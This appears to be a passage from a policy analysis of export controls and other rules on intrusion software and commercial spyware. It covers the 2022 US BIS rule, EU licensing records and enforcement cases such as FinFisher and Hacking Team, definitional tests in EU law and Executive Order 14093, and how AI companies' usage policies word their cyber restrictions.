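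BIS misplaced an "or" in the first of these carve-outs. The interim text allowed artifacts relating to such an incident "or to police or judicial bodies", and the first "or" turned one permission into two. Read literally, the clause let exporters send artifacts to anyone in the three countries and any cybersecurity item to their police. BIS corrected the error in May 2022.

### Three exports under the 2022 rule

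Suppose a researcher in Texas reports a flaw to a software maker in Brazil, sending a working exploit and an unpublished explanation of how it defeats the phone's protections. The exploit is not on the list. Her explanation would normally fall under 4E001.c, the American version of the technology entry, but it is excluded because she is sending it to the company responsible for the fix so that the company can make one. She needs neither a license nor ACE. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm this for private disclosures that neither side intends to publish.

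The answer is the same if she reports the flaw through a bug bounty organizer, a national incident response team or the maker's own system administrators. BIS counts all of them as responsible for remediation, so HP's worry about the Tokyo contest would probably not arise under this wording.

If the maker belongs to a Group D government, whether the researcher needs a license depends on what she sends. BIS's questions and answers say that exports to such governments "require a license even if the export is for 'vulnerability disclosure'", but this applies only to items that are still controlled. The interim rule explains that the exemption for know-how applies whoever the recipient is. The researcher may send her explanation to a state-owned company in China without a license, but she needs one to send a private tool for delivering the exploit. Someone who reads only the questions and answers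 could easily conclude that she needs a license for both.

The second case is a penetration-testing product sold to a foreign police force. Such products usually encrypt their traffic, and those that do remain under encryption entry 5D002 and its exception, ENC. A version without encryption, or with its encryption securely disabled, falls under 4D004. Source code for the intrusion functions can also fall under 4D004 when the company exports it separately.

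ACE covers a sale of the 4D004 version to the police in Germany, which is not in Group D. The seller needs a license to sell it to the police in Israel, because the carve-out for Israeli police covers digital artifacts but not products. A private company in Israel could receive the same product under ACE, since Israel is in neither D:1 nor D:5.

The German sale then has to pass the last step. The police can authorize a test of their own network because they own it. But if the seller has reason to know that the police will use the product to get into suspects' phones, ACE is unavailable. The regulation mentions only permission from the system's owner, operator or administrator, so a court warrant does not seem to count. The seller would have to apply for a license even though the operation may be lawful in Germany.

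This last step separates FinFisher from a testing company better than anything in the 2013 text. Commercial spyware is made to enter devices without the owner's permission, and a vendor that markets it to police can hardly deny knowing this. ACE should therefore be unavailable for most spyware in every country, including allied ones. But the condition affects only the exception, and the underlying entries still describe both products in the same words.

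Under the interim rule, a company could have avoided this condition by adding encryption to a controlled tool. The tool would then have moved into the encryption entries and been eligible for export under ENC, which had no such condition. In the final rule, BIS added an equivalent condition to ENC for network penetration tools, code-breaking items and automated tools that analyze networks for vulnerabilities.

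The third case is an incident responder who shares malware. A security team at a New York bank finds an exploit, an implant and the intruder's control program, and wants colleagues in São Paulo to examine them. As in the London example, the exploit and the implant need no license. Malware on a victim's machine that can itself deliver or direct further malware needs no license either, because BIS treats it as intrusion software too.

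The control program, which ran on the intruder's own server, is a 4D004 item. The Wassenaar exemption for incident response does not cover it, but ACE does, because the Brazilian office is a private user outside D:1 and D:5. The bank could also send the program to its Shanghai office, which qualifies as a US subsidiary, as a financial firm and as part of an incident response. Chinese police investigating the same break-in could receive the samples without a license, but not the control program.

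BIS also answered some questions that had troubled American testers in 2015. It said that running a testing tool on a foreign client's network from a server in the United States is not an export. Carrying the tool on a laptop to a client abroad usually qualifies for an older exception for tools of the trade. Installing it on the client's network may be an export, and the tester must then work through the five steps. Under ACE, headquarters can send a commercial testing tool to a foreign subsidiary in any country not under embargo, which covers the example Iván Arce gave Bratus.

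### Complaints about the repaired rule

Lawyers complained less about the interim rule's scope than about the effort of applying it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Releases Interim Final Rule on Export Controls for Cybersecurity Items* (2021) found that the rule added "considerable complexity" for the security community. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) argued that ACE depended so much on the facts of each case that it would be useful only for a narrow set of exports. That seems too pessimistic for a tester with private clients in Europe or Latin America, who will usually qualify, though it is fairer for a company with customers in China or contracts with foreign governments.

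BIS estimated that the rule would lead to 170 extra license applications a year. At about half an hour each and $30 an hour, they would cost exporters $2,520. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, though nobody offered another figure. The estimate is weak because BIS had no shipment data for the new entries and extrapolated from total exports of telecommunications and computer services. It also counted only the time spent on applications and left out the commenter's concern, the cost of finding out whether an application is necessary.

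One company objected to the license requirement for people who act on behalf of a Group D government. It argued that American firms would have to check the affiliations of foreign researchers and bug bounty hunters before talking to them, which would discourage cooperation. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but it kept the requirement because without it a government could obtain controlled items through a consultant.

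In an example from BIS, an American incident responder plans to train the security staff of a corporate partner in a D:1 country, which ACE allows. She then learns that a few local officials will attend, along with consultants who advise them. If the course includes controlled material, she now needs a license.

Other commenters thought the two exemptions were too narrow. Researchers often share exploit techniques without any particular flaw or incident in mind, and defenders want to prevent attacks as well as respond to them. Commenters suggested exempting preventive work too, or treating exploits shared for research as fundamental research. BIS refused to change the text, replying that much of this sharing was never controlled, including descriptions of attackers' tactics and warnings that a product may have a flaw.

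That answer works for most threat reports, but it doesn't help someone who wants to share an unpublished method for defeating a new memory protection with a trusted group of researchers. The exemption doesn't apply because nobody in the group is responsible for a fix. ACE covers members in Canada or France, but the sender needs a license to share the method with a private researcher in China or a scientist at a state laboratory in Israel. The sender therefore has to know where each member lives and who employs them.

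In its answers on training, BIS leaves a similar judgment to the exporter. A university course open to the public is outside the regulations, and exercises in which staff practice attacking and defending their own network may be exempt. Teaching a foreign organization to exploit a flaw, with the intent of helping it attack others, is neither exempt nor eligible for ACE. BIS advises trainers to ask who is receiving the training, why, what they will learn, and what they will do with it.

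Several commenters asked when an exporter has "reason to know" that a customer will break into other people's systems. BIS said the phrase means the same as "knowledge" elsewhere in its regulations and referred them to its general know-your-customer guidance. It declined to write guidance specific to surveillance, although "reason to know" is the condition that most clearly distinguishes a spyware sale from a security test.

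## Checking the result: did the control reach the spyware trade?

Governments adopted the control to slow the sale of spyware to repressive states, so it had to do that as well as spare researchers. Most of the evidence on whether it slowed those sales comes from the European Union, where exporters had needed licenses for about seven years when the American rule took effect.

### A common list and national decisions

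The EU added the 2013 entries to its list of dual-use items, which binds every member state, but national officials still decided who got a license and what kind. An individual license covers one exporter and one foreign customer, so officials can look at the buyer. A global license can cover many countries and leaves much of the checking to the company.

Under criteria agreed in 2008, EU states must refuse an export if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer will use it for internal repression, according to Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026). The EU's 2021 rewrite of its dual-use rules refers to these criteria, but each national authority judges for itself whether a risk is clear.

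### What the licensing records contain

In 2024 the member states received 320 applications to export surveillance technology, to 71 destinations. They granted 293 licenses and refused 13, according to the European Commission's *implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026). They refused about 4% of the cases they decided, down from about 6% in 2023, when they granted 330 licenses and refused 20. For other dual-use goods in 2024, states reported 487 refusals and 18,549 individual licenses, a refusal rate under 3%. Surveillance exports may get slightly closer scrutiny, but refusal rates are a rough guide because companies tend not to apply when they expect a refusal.

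Only 18 of the 320 applications concerned intrusion software, although its definition had drawn more than 260 comments in Washington. Another 233 were for systems that intercept phone traffic, which the list covers in a separate entry, and 46 were for software that police use to analyze intercepted communications. Perhaps few European companies export intrusion software, as BIS had expected in 2015. Some sellers may also not be applying.

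The published figures don't show whether the control reached the spyware trade. Under guidelines the Commission issued in January 2024, the annual report lists types of technology and destinations separately and gives grants and refusals only as EU totals. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the 18 applications succeeded or which governments wanted the software.

Human Rights Watch argues that this defeats the 2021 rules, which promised public information on applications by item, country and decision. The Commission replied that fuller figures might identify the exporters because there were so few of them. That is a risk where a country has a single spyware vendor, but the rules do not guarantee the vendor anonymity, and outsiders have most reason to want the figures for those countries.

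Because the published figures show so little, the group had already asked all 27 member states for their records. Human Rights Watch (2026) announced in May that it had received data from nearly half of the countries that report to the Commission. According to The Record's *European countries are exporting surveillance tech to countries with poor human rights*, the data show companies in Bulgaria, Poland, Finland, Denmark, Estonia and the Czech Republic selling to more than two dozen countries with histories of abuse. France, Greece, Spain, Germany and Italy are known exporters but are not among the six, so the data probably leave out much of the trade.

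Earlier records are even thinner. The European Commission's *implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) explains that states reported licensing data voluntarily from 2013 and that the new reporting rules first applied to figures for 2022. There is almost no data from before 2015 for comparison, because the control was not yet in force.

### Bulgaria's licenses for Circles

The most detailed records come from Bulgaria. Human Rights Watch (2026) described licenses that the country granted between 2018 and 2023 to Circles, a surveillance company that began in Cyprus. The licenses covered 15 destinations, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates. The customers included intelligence services, police forces, armies and private companies.

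One Circles product intercepts a target's phone calls remotely, and another tracks the location of mobile subscribers for intelligence operations. Both probably exploit weaknesses in the system that telephone networks use to communicate with one another. Neither appears to interfere with the phone itself, so they are unlikely to count as intrusion software, and Bulgaria licensed them as interception and monitoring equipment. The Star's *Europe exports spyware to human rights abusers, watchdog says* (2026) reports that Bulgaria also exported intrusion software, though it is unclear which company sold it.

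A license does not prove that an export took place, and Circles did not answer questions about its sales. Bulgaria's economy minister said the country does not allow exports that conflict with its human rights commitments. The Commission said member states "are solely responsible for licensing decisions on dual-use exports".

Some of the licenses were for sales to NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus, and its affiliate Q Cyber Technologies in Israel. NSO Group's owner bought Circles in 2014. A Bulgarian official who approves a sale to another surveillance company abroad may learn little about who will eventually use the product.

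### Hacking Team's 46 countries

The drafters had products like Hacking Team's spyware in mind, and the Italian company went through the licensing system. On 3 April 2015, three months after the control took effect, Italy gave the company a global license to sell in 46 countries without further approval, according to Help Net Security's *Hacking Team's global export license revoked*. The list included Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt and Ethiopia. A year earlier, Human Rights Watch had documented Ethiopia's use of the company's spyware against journalists and opposition members living abroad.

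Officials knew who the vendor was, what it sold and where it wanted to sell, and they approved every destination, so the wording of the control was not at fault in this case.

Hacking Team's leaked e-mails brought it months of bad publicity from July 2015. In early 2016 the torture and killing of Giulio Regeni, an Italian graduate student, in Cairo damaged Italy's relations with Egypt, a Hacking Team customer. The ministry then revoked the global license, citing "changed political circumstances" in several of the company's markets, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Democracy Digest's *Hacking Team penalized for Regeni murder*. Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* connects the revocation with both events.

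The ministry withdrew Hacking Team's blanket export permission in response to a scandal, which it could not have done if spyware had needed no license. But it did not ban the exports. *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016) reports that the company, which confirmed the decision on 6 April 2016, could still sell within the EU and apply for permission to sell to other countries one by one. Its spokesman said that it "expects to be given approvals".

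### FinFisher's Bulgarian seller

Germany was stricter on paper. As of June 2019, it had issued no export licenses for intrusion software since the requirement began, according to *Illegal Spyware Exports* by the German civil-liberties group GFF. Yet new versions of FinSpy kept turning up in Egypt, Myanmar and Turkey, according to *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations* (2023) by the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR).

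In a statement quoted in WorldECR's *Four indicted in Germany for violating export controls on surveillance software* (2023), Munich prosecutors called the license requirement an "existential threat" to the FinFisher group. They allege that the group set up a network of companies to make its foreign sales appear lawful, while managers in Munich continued to run everything.

In late January 2015, weeks after the control took effect, the group signed a €5.04 million contract to supply Turkey with monitoring software, hardware, support and training. The paperwork named a Bulgarian company as the seller and a "General Directorate for Customs Control" in Ankara as the buyer. According to the prosecutors, no such directorate existed, and the real customer was the Turkish intelligence service, MIT.

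Bulgaria applied the same EU list, so moving the contract there did not remove the need for a license. According to the prosecutors, the move served to hide the connection with Munich.

In the summer of 2017, FinSpy appeared on a fake version of a Turkish opposition movement's website, disguised as an app for demonstrators. Technical analysis showed that FinFisher had made this version after the license requirement began. GFF, ECCHR, Reporters Without Borders and the news site netzpolitik.org filed a criminal complaint in July 2019. Meister's *German Made State Malware Company FinFisher Raided* reports that investigators searched premises in Munich and Romania in October 2020. Prosecutors later seized the group's accounts, and FinFisher stopped trading and filed for insolvency in March 2022. Prosecutors charged four former executives in May 2023, more than eight years after the Turkish contract.

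### First Wap in Jakarta

First Wap, a phone-tracking company with German and Austrian executives, is registered in Indonesia, which does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its founder was living in Jakarta when he started it in the 1990s, so it did not move there to escape the 2013 control. The location was still useful. Amnesty International's *Europe* (2025) says that companies like First Wap get around export rules by running most of their foreign business from places where they can avoid oversight.

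In June 2025, undercover reporters met First Wap's executives at a surveillance trade fair in Prague, posing as brokers for clients in West African countries including Niger, whose military government is under EU sanctions. European Press Prize's *Surveillance secrets* notes that licensing in Germany and other EU states would have ruled out such a buyer.

According to Lighthouse Reports' *Surveillance Secrets*, Günther Rudolph, an Austrian executive, told the supposed client that he could "go to prison" for arranging the deal, then explained how the company could supply the software anyway. The executives suggested routing the sale through Jakarta with another manager's signature. On hidden camera, they also discussed setting up shell companies to sell to sanctioned customers, according to an account by IJ4EU, a fund for cross-border journalism, also titled *Surveillance Secrets*.

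Rudolph evidently took European law seriously, though he may have been more afraid of the sanctions than of export licensing. First Wap's product, Altamides, tracks people by sending queries through telephone networks, as Circles' products appear to do. A better definition of intrusion software would not have affected Altamides, wherever First Wap was based.

Indonesia also receives spyware through intermediaries. Amnesty International's *Global* (2024) traced sales to the country involving Q Cyber Technologies' Luxembourg company, the spyware group Intellexa, two Israeli vendors and a Malaysian firm linked to FinFisher, along with brokers and resellers in Singapore and Indonesia. Amnesty did not claim that the companies always meant to hide the trade, but the arrangement makes it hard for a regulator in any one country to see both the maker and the final customer. Most states publish no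 reports on dual-use exports, and those that do usually leave out company names, according to Amnesty's *A Web of Surveillance* (2024).

Other vendors work from countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Ruohonen and Kimppa point out that Israel, China and Brazil are not members. Israel licenses spyware exports under its own law, so Israeli vendors still face controls, but the Israeli government decides which buyers are acceptable.

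### Did licensing help?

Supporters of the control can point to several results. Licensing created documents that name products and customers, and without them Human Rights Watch could not have shown what Bulgaria approved. Italy could revoke Hacking Team's permission to export. German prosecutors only had to prove that FinFisher's executives had knowingly exported without a license, which is much easier than proving that Turkey had abused anyone. FinFisher collapsed after the prosecutors seized its accounts.

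These results depended heavily on outsiders. A leak exposed Hacking Team's customers, and civil-society groups supplied the analysis that started the FinFisher case. For that analysis, technical experts had to obtain spyware samples and take them apart, which could have been harder if the control had covered samples.

The export rules had not put any of the vendors' executives in prison either. EDRi's *Predatorgate*, an article by a European digital-rights network, says that civil society's efforts effectively shut down FinFisher and Hacking Team but did not lead to convictions of executives. The article welcomed a February 2026 ruling in which an Athens court convicted Tal Dillian, the founder of Intellexa and a co-founder of Circles, over the use of his company's spyware against journalists, politicians and others in Greece. Dillian has said he will appeal. The case relied on Greek law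 protecting private communications, which applies to the spying itself and not to the export of the tool.

Critics of the control said it would burden researchers while spyware sales continued. The sales did continue, and Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for the 2013 control, now says the control has had limited ability to restrict the trade. The burden on researchers is harder to establish, because the documented cases, mainly the Tokyo contest and the Newcastle dissertation, date from 2015, and the 2017 exemptions removed one of the main causes.

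The parts of the control that most worried researchers seem to have contributed little to enforcement. Hacking Team and FinFisher sold finished spyware systems to governments. The cases against them did not depend on whether explaining an exploit privately requires a license, although the Turkish contract did include training and support. Governments could probably have exempted vulnerability research from the start without losing either case.

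The control may have prevented sales that left no trace. A company may have turned down a customer because it expected a refusal, or a government may have bought a worse product. The EU's figures can't show this, and the fall in refusals from 20 to 13 could mean that companies had become more careful or that officials had become more lenient.

The Commission was due to begin evaluating the 2021 rules in September 2026. Human Rights Watch wants the Commission to publish the exporter, customer, destination, value and outcome of every application, with the reasons for each decision. Researchers could then check whether officials keep approving sales to a government after evidence of abuse appears, as Italy did for Ethiopia in 2015.

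## Choosing what the definition turns on: technique, purpose, user or consent

The 2013 definition leaves out who will use a product and against whom, the facts that mattered most in the Hacking Team and First Wap cases. More recent surveillance rules depend more directly on these facts.

A drafter can define a forbidden tool or activity by its technique, its purpose, its user, or a lack of consent. The choice determines who has to establish which facts, and a rule works badly if the people applying it can't establish them.

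### Technique

Apart from the phrase "specially designed", the 2013 control defines intrusion software by its technique. An engineer can apply most of the definition by examining what the program does, without knowing who will buy it. The definition therefore cannot distinguish a bank's security tester from a police agency that targets a journalist, and a spy can avoid it by changing the technique.

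### Purpose: the EU regulation of 2021

The European Union (2021) used a different definition in its revised dual-use regulation, 2021/821. A "cyber-surveillance item" is a dual-use product "specially designed" for the covert surveillance of natural persons (living human beings) by watching, copying, gathering or analyzing data on computer or telecommunication systems. Software that monitors a factory's machines is therefore outside the definition.

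The wording does not mention memory protections or execution paths. An exploit generator is not a cyber-surveillance item, because it is not built mainly to watch people. A phone tracker like First Wap's could be one, even though it works without accessing the phone itself. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, list services that trick telephone companies' servers into revealing a phone's location among the products the EU rule might cover. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed adding such tools to the Wassenaar list, but Bromley and Maletta think political divisions among Wassenaar members make that unlikely soon.

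The definition matters mostly for products that are not on the control list. Article 5 of the regulation is a "catch-all" that can require a license for unlisted cyber-surveillance items if they are, or may be, intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. A national authority can tell an exporter that a particular sale needs a license. An exporter who learns of an intended misuse while checking a customer must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a license.

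The EU added this purpose test to the 2013 entries without narrowing them. Listed products still need a license even if the use is legitimate, so the new definition doesn't help a company that exports a private exploit generator for security testing.

The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), which the Commission published that October, explain the definition to exporters. They interpret "specially designed" as a test of main purpose. Covert surveillance must have been the main reason for developing the product, though the product may have other uses. Surveillance is covert if the person under observation "cannot objectively expect" it, so covertness depends on that person's position and not the operator's. The guidelines also give examples of what the definition does not cover:

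- cameras that film people in public places, because they do not collect data from information or telecommunication systems
- products for purely commercial uses such as billing, marketing or network security
- equipment that jams mobile phones, because it collects no data
- intrusion software that modifies a system
- forensic tools that are not specially designed for covert surveillance

Some of these exclusions are uncertain. A camera is outside the definition, but a complete system that combines cameras with AI could fall inside it, and so might facial recognition software that analyzes stored video. Bromley and Maletta find it hard to see how software that uses footage from visible street cameras could be designed for covert surveillance. Under the guidelines, however, observation in a public place can count as covert if someone uses the data for purposes the people filmed do not know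 about, which partly resolves this difficulty.

They also think the definition could cover vulnerability scanners, which check a network for known flaws. That seems unlikely for an ordinary scanner, since its main purpose is to examine machines and the regulation generally treats network security products as harmless. A component such as a traffic-inspection device is a harder case, because its maker may sell it for managing networks and learn only later that a customer has built it into a monitoring center.

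The duty to notify applies only if the exporter has "positive knowledge" of the intended misuse, and a theoretical risk is not enough. This protects a company whose product someone unexpectedly abuses, but it also rewards a company that avoids asking questions. To prevent this, the guidelines require exporters to take active steps to learn about their customers. They list warning signs, such as marketing that promotes a product for covert surveillance, or a customer with obvious ties to a government with a record of repression.

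A vendor could still rewrite its brochure to describe its product as a network security tool and sell it through a reseller with a clean record. The law firm Hughes Hubbard notes that the guidelines are not legally binding on exporters. SIPRI's researchers reported in 2024 that governments had made little use of the catch-all, probably because exporters were unsure how to apply it. Businesses that commented on a 2023 draft wanted practical examples and case studies of products that might need a license, but the final guidelines contain no case studies.

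The main-purpose test would have excluded much of the security research that the 2013 wording covered, but it requires more information about the product's history and customers. Article 5 also leaves out a good deal of spying. An app that a jealous husband uses to read his wife's messages is designed for covert surveillance, but his use of it is not internal repression and might not count as a serious human rights violation under the regulation.

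### Purpose in use: the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies a purpose test to conduct. Since February 2025 its Article 5 has banned a list of practices, several of which concern surveillance:

- building or expanding facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security-camera footage
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
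- sorting individuals by biometric data to deduce characteristics such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, except in a few situations such as searching for a kidnapping victim

None of these bans covers facial recognition as a technology. A phone may recognize its owner's face, and a company may use the same method to check employees at a door. The bans on scraping, emotion inference and biometric sorting also apply to companies that sell a system for the forbidden purpose. The ban on real-time identification applies only to use, so a company may still make and sell such a system.

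This test is easier to apply than one that depends on a distant customer's plans, because the person carrying out a practice usually knows what they are doing. Researchers also face less risk, because the Act does not apply to AI systems that people develop and use solely for scientific research. A university can therefore study how emotion recognition fails without deploying it on workers.

A list is weak because it covers only what its drafters thought of. The Act's ban on real-time identification does not cover police who identify protesters from recordings a week later, although separate, looser rules do. The ban on untargeted scraping does not apply to a man who collects photographs of one woman. Software that judges an employee's mood from the text of her e-mails is probably outside the ban on inferring emotions, because the Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric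 data such as faces and voices.

The Act defines real-time identification to include short delays, so that police cannot escape the ban by waiting a few minutes before running a search. But it leaves a much larger gap by exempting systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. This allows intelligence services, which are among the main customers for spyware, to use systems that the police may not.

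### The user and the vendor: Executive Order 14093

The US government took another approach when it restricted its own purchases of spyware. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14093* (2023) defines commercial spyware as an "end-to-end software suite" that can gain remote access to a computer without the consent of its user, administrator or owner. The purpose of the access must be to obtain the computer's content, record audio or video, or track its location.

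The phrase "end-to-end" covers products such as Pegasus but not an individual exploit. A commercial penetration-testing suite could meet the definition, because it can also break into computers and copy files. But the order exempts testing, research, analysis and cybersecurity, as well as criminal investigations into the sale or use of spyware. This exemption is broader than the one the Wassenaar members added in 2017. It works largely because only federal agencies use it, whereas a private spyware company could describe almost anything as "research".

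Agencies may use commercial spyware unless they determine that it poses significant security risks to the government or significant risks of improper use by foreigners. That determination depends mainly on the vendor and its customers. One warning sign is that a foreign government has used the vendor's spyware to intimidate journalists, activists or political opponents. Another is that the vendor sells to governments that the State Department's annual reports credibly link to systematic repression. Agencies must also consider whether the vendor took steps to stop abuse, such as canceling a contract.

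This requires much more information than a technique test. The Director of National Intelligence must prepare a classified assessment of spyware vendors and their foreign customers every six months. A senior official must certify that a product does not pose the listed risks. The agency must then notify the president's national security adviser and wait up to seven days before using the product. An official can waive a prohibition for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances.

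The order was still in effect in mid-2026, under the Trump administration. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relied on it that spring to justify its use of a spyware tool. In July, Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, demanded proof of compliance in a letter that the committee published (HSGAC, 2026).

#### The Paragon contract

In September 2024, ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon Solutions, an Israeli-founded company whose spyware, Graphite, can break into a phone without the user clicking anything. The government stopped work on the contract in October, a week after the news broke, to check that it complied with the order, according to the digital-rights group Access Now. An American private equity firm then bought Paragon and merged it with REDLattice. In August 2025, ICE revived the contract.

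Cooper Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, called this an "end run" around the order, which he described as a ban on spyware under foreign control. A sale to American owners would remove that objection, but the order also covers a vendor's record of abuse, whoever owns the company. WhatsApp found in 2025 that Paragon's spyware had targeted more than 90 of its users, and independent researchers confirmed infections on the phones of journalists and activists in Italy, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026). The order gave officials a reason to refuse Graphite after the sale, but it left the decision to the agency that wanted the product.

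ICE (2026) told Congress in a letter on 1 April 2026 that its acting head had certified that an unnamed spyware tool posed none of the significant risks. Under the order, only six officials can certify this: the secretaries of defense and homeland security, the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, and the directors of the CIA and the National Security Agency. Only the attorney general may delegate the certification, and only to the deputy attorney general. The head of ICE is not on the list, so his certification does not appear to satisfy the order unless the homeland security secretary also made one.

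Federal records show that ICE closed out the Paragon contract in January 2026. Outsiders do not know whether ICE still has access to Graphite through another company. Peters's staff requested a briefing in December 2025 and again in January, but had received no substantive answer by late July. A test based on the customer's and vendor's history can be good, but here the evidence is mostly secret and the user also decides whether the test is met.

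#### Gaps in the order

The order does not cover spyware that the government writes itself, and it does not mention state or local agencies, as Crowell & Moring's *Spy Games* points out. It also defines remote access as reaching a computer through an external network while someone else physically possesses it. *ICE Quietly Splurges Cash on Phone-Hacking Tech* (Neal, 2026) reported that ICE had set aside $96 million for Cellebrite systems, which extract data from phones and other devices, for investigations of "non-cooperative subjects". The order does not apply when agents are holding the phone, even if the owner has not consented. The order probably does not cover phone trackers like First Wap's either, because they never enter the phone.

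Lists of forbidden vendors have a similar weakness, because a government can change them for political reasons. The US Treasury lifted sanctions on three people connected with the spyware maker Intellexa in December 2025, and a Greek court convicted one of them the following February. NSO Group has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since 2021. It has spent nearly $8 million lobbying the US government since 2020, and in late 2025 it appointed a former Trump lawyer and ambassador as its chairman. Michigan Public reports that leaving the list is thought to be its main priority. A vendor can also change its name or sell through an intermediary, so a user test needs regular updating and a way to find out who is behind a purchase.

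### Owner authorization and the consent of the monitored person

Permission from a system's owner is a good way to distinguish a penetration test from a break-in, because the owner bears most of the harm if something goes wrong. It doesn't work well for identifying spying on a person, because the target may not own the phone she carries or the network she uses.

#### The stalker who owns the phone

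Suppose a man buys his wife a phone, sets it up, and installs a hidden app that sends him her messages and location. Because he is the phone's owner and administrator, a rule against access "without the owner's authorization" does not cover him, but a rule against secretly monitoring someone without that person's consent does.

The wording of Executive Order 14093 blurs the two. Software is spyware if it can gain access "without the consent of the user, administrator, or owner", which could mean that none of the three has agreed or that at least one has not. Under the first reading, the husband's consent keeps the software outside the definition even if his wife refuses. Under the second, her refusal makes it spyware, but a company's IT department would also lack consent if it remotely checked the files on an infected laptop while the employee who used it was on vacation.

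The ambiguity does little harm in the order, because federal agencies rarely own the phones of the people they investigate, but it would matter a great deal in a rule for private customers. The order is clearer about a vendor's record. One warning sign is that a foreign government used the spyware to monitor an American "without such person's consent" and without proper legal authorization. The consent that counts here is that of the person under surveillance.

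#### The employer who owns the laptop

An employer normally owns its employees' laptops and has good reasons to scan them for malware. Asking every employee for consent adds little protection, since few people can safely refuse their employer. It could also block investigations, because an employee who is stealing customer data will not agree to one.

Notice is often more useful than consent in this case. Under the EU guidelines, surveillance is covert when people cannot objectively expect it. Staff who know that the company scans their laptops for malware can expect the scan, but not the secret use of the same data to find out who is organizing a union. The AI Act is stricter about inferring emotions at work. Its ban has no exception for employers who own the equipment or for employees who agree.

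#### The state that owns the network

A state-owned telephone company can authorize a monitoring system on its own lines because it owns and operates them, even if the system can read the traffic of everyone in the country. Under the US license exception ACE, the seller must consider whether the owner, operator or administrator has authorized the access, so this sale might well pass that part of the test. Only the separate restriction on government customers would stop it, and only in some countries. The EU guidelines treat internet-monitoring systems as covert, regardless of who owns the network, because the people whose communications they intercept do not know about it.

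#### Why consent from everyone does not work

A rule that always required the monitored person's consent would also fail. A security team watching an intruder move through its network does not have the intruder's consent. A forensic laboratory that examines a journalist's phone with her consent will also see messages from people who never agreed. Police with a warrant search without consent, and most countries accept that some such searches are necessary.

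An exception for lawful surveillance is therefore hard to avoid, but one that required only legality would help the governments the Wassenaar drafters worried about most, because a repressive state can make almost any spying legal. The executive order's phrase "proper legal authorization, safeguards, and oversight" is better because it requires some check on the agency as well as a law. But the phrase is vague, and a private company would find it difficult to judge another country's courts.

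It is better to require permission from the person who could be harmed. The bank can authorize a tester to open one harmless file on a bank phone, but its authorization should not cover reading the employee's private messages to make the demonstration more impressive.

Both kinds of permission are easy to claim falsely. An outsider who can contact the owner can check a contract that names the systems and dates of a test. A monitored person's consent is harder to verify, especially if the person asking for help controls the monitored person's phone and e-mail. A victim may also agree under threat.

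The table sets out the typical errors of each test.

| Test and example | Who must know what | Typical over-inclusion | Typical under-inclusion | How to get around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique (2013 Wassenaar control) | The developer must know how the program works | Exploit generators, private testing tools | Spying with stolen passwords or through the telephone network | Change the method |
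| Design purpose (EU regulation 2021/821) | The exporter must know why the maker developed the product and, for unlisted items, how the buyer will use it | Some components and biometric tools | General-purpose products that buyers turn to spying | Rewrite the marketing, avoid asking questions |
| Named practice (EU AI Act) | The person using the system must know what they are doing with it | Unusual but harmless uses that match the description | Practices not on the list, national security uses | Adjust the practice slightly, claim an exempt purpose |
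| User or vendor (Executive Order 14093) | The buyer or regulator must know who controls the vendor and how its customers behave | Reformed vendors, lawful uses of a vendor's products | New abusers, government-made tools | Change owners, use an intermediary, lobby for removal from a list |
| Owner authorization (license exception ACE) | The seller or tester must know who owns the system and what they approved | Testing or rescue work when the owner cannot be reached | Stalkers, employers and states that own the device or network | Buy the device, forge an authorization letter |
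| Consent of the monitored person (part of Executive Order 14093) | The person doing the monitoring must know whether the target freely agreed | Incident response, fraud investigations, searches with a warrant | Consent given under pressure | Coerce the target, hide consent in a long form |

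## Comparing the wording of current AI usage policies

AI companies combine several of these tests in one document. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both put new usage policies into force in November 2026. The two policies forbid much the same hacking and spying, but Anthropic's lists eight kinds of forbidden cyber activity and then exempts authorized security work, while OpenAI's covers hacking in a single line and has no general exemption for security research.

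Anthropic and OpenAI each decide whether someone has broken the usage rules they wrote. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, its Safeguards Team can warn, restrict or cut off users it suspects of a violation. The policy applies to anyone who sends input to Claude, including through another company's app. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) let the company withhold access when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Customers who think OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal only to OpenAI.

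### Anthropic's rules on breaking into systems

Anthropic's cyber section forbids compromising computer systems "Without Authorization", and six of the eight items under that heading repeat the condition in some form. Without permission, users may not exploit flaws, bypass security controls or build tools that intercept communications. Two of the six items require permission from the system's owner. The other four don't specify who must give it, which could matter if a bank authorizes a test of servers it rents from a cloud company.

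The remaining two items have no such condition. One forbids users to "create or distribute malware, ransomware, or other types of malicious code". The other forbids denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. It also forbids tools for carrying out these attacks or for managing networks of hijacked computers.

Security professionals can have good reasons to do both. Banks pay testers to imitate ransomware to see whether staff notice it and the backups work. An online shop may flood its own site before a big sale to find out how much traffic it can handle. A lawyer could argue that Anthropic put the condition in six items and deliberately left it out of two. But the heading applies to all eight, and code that a bank ordered for a test isn't obviously "malicious".

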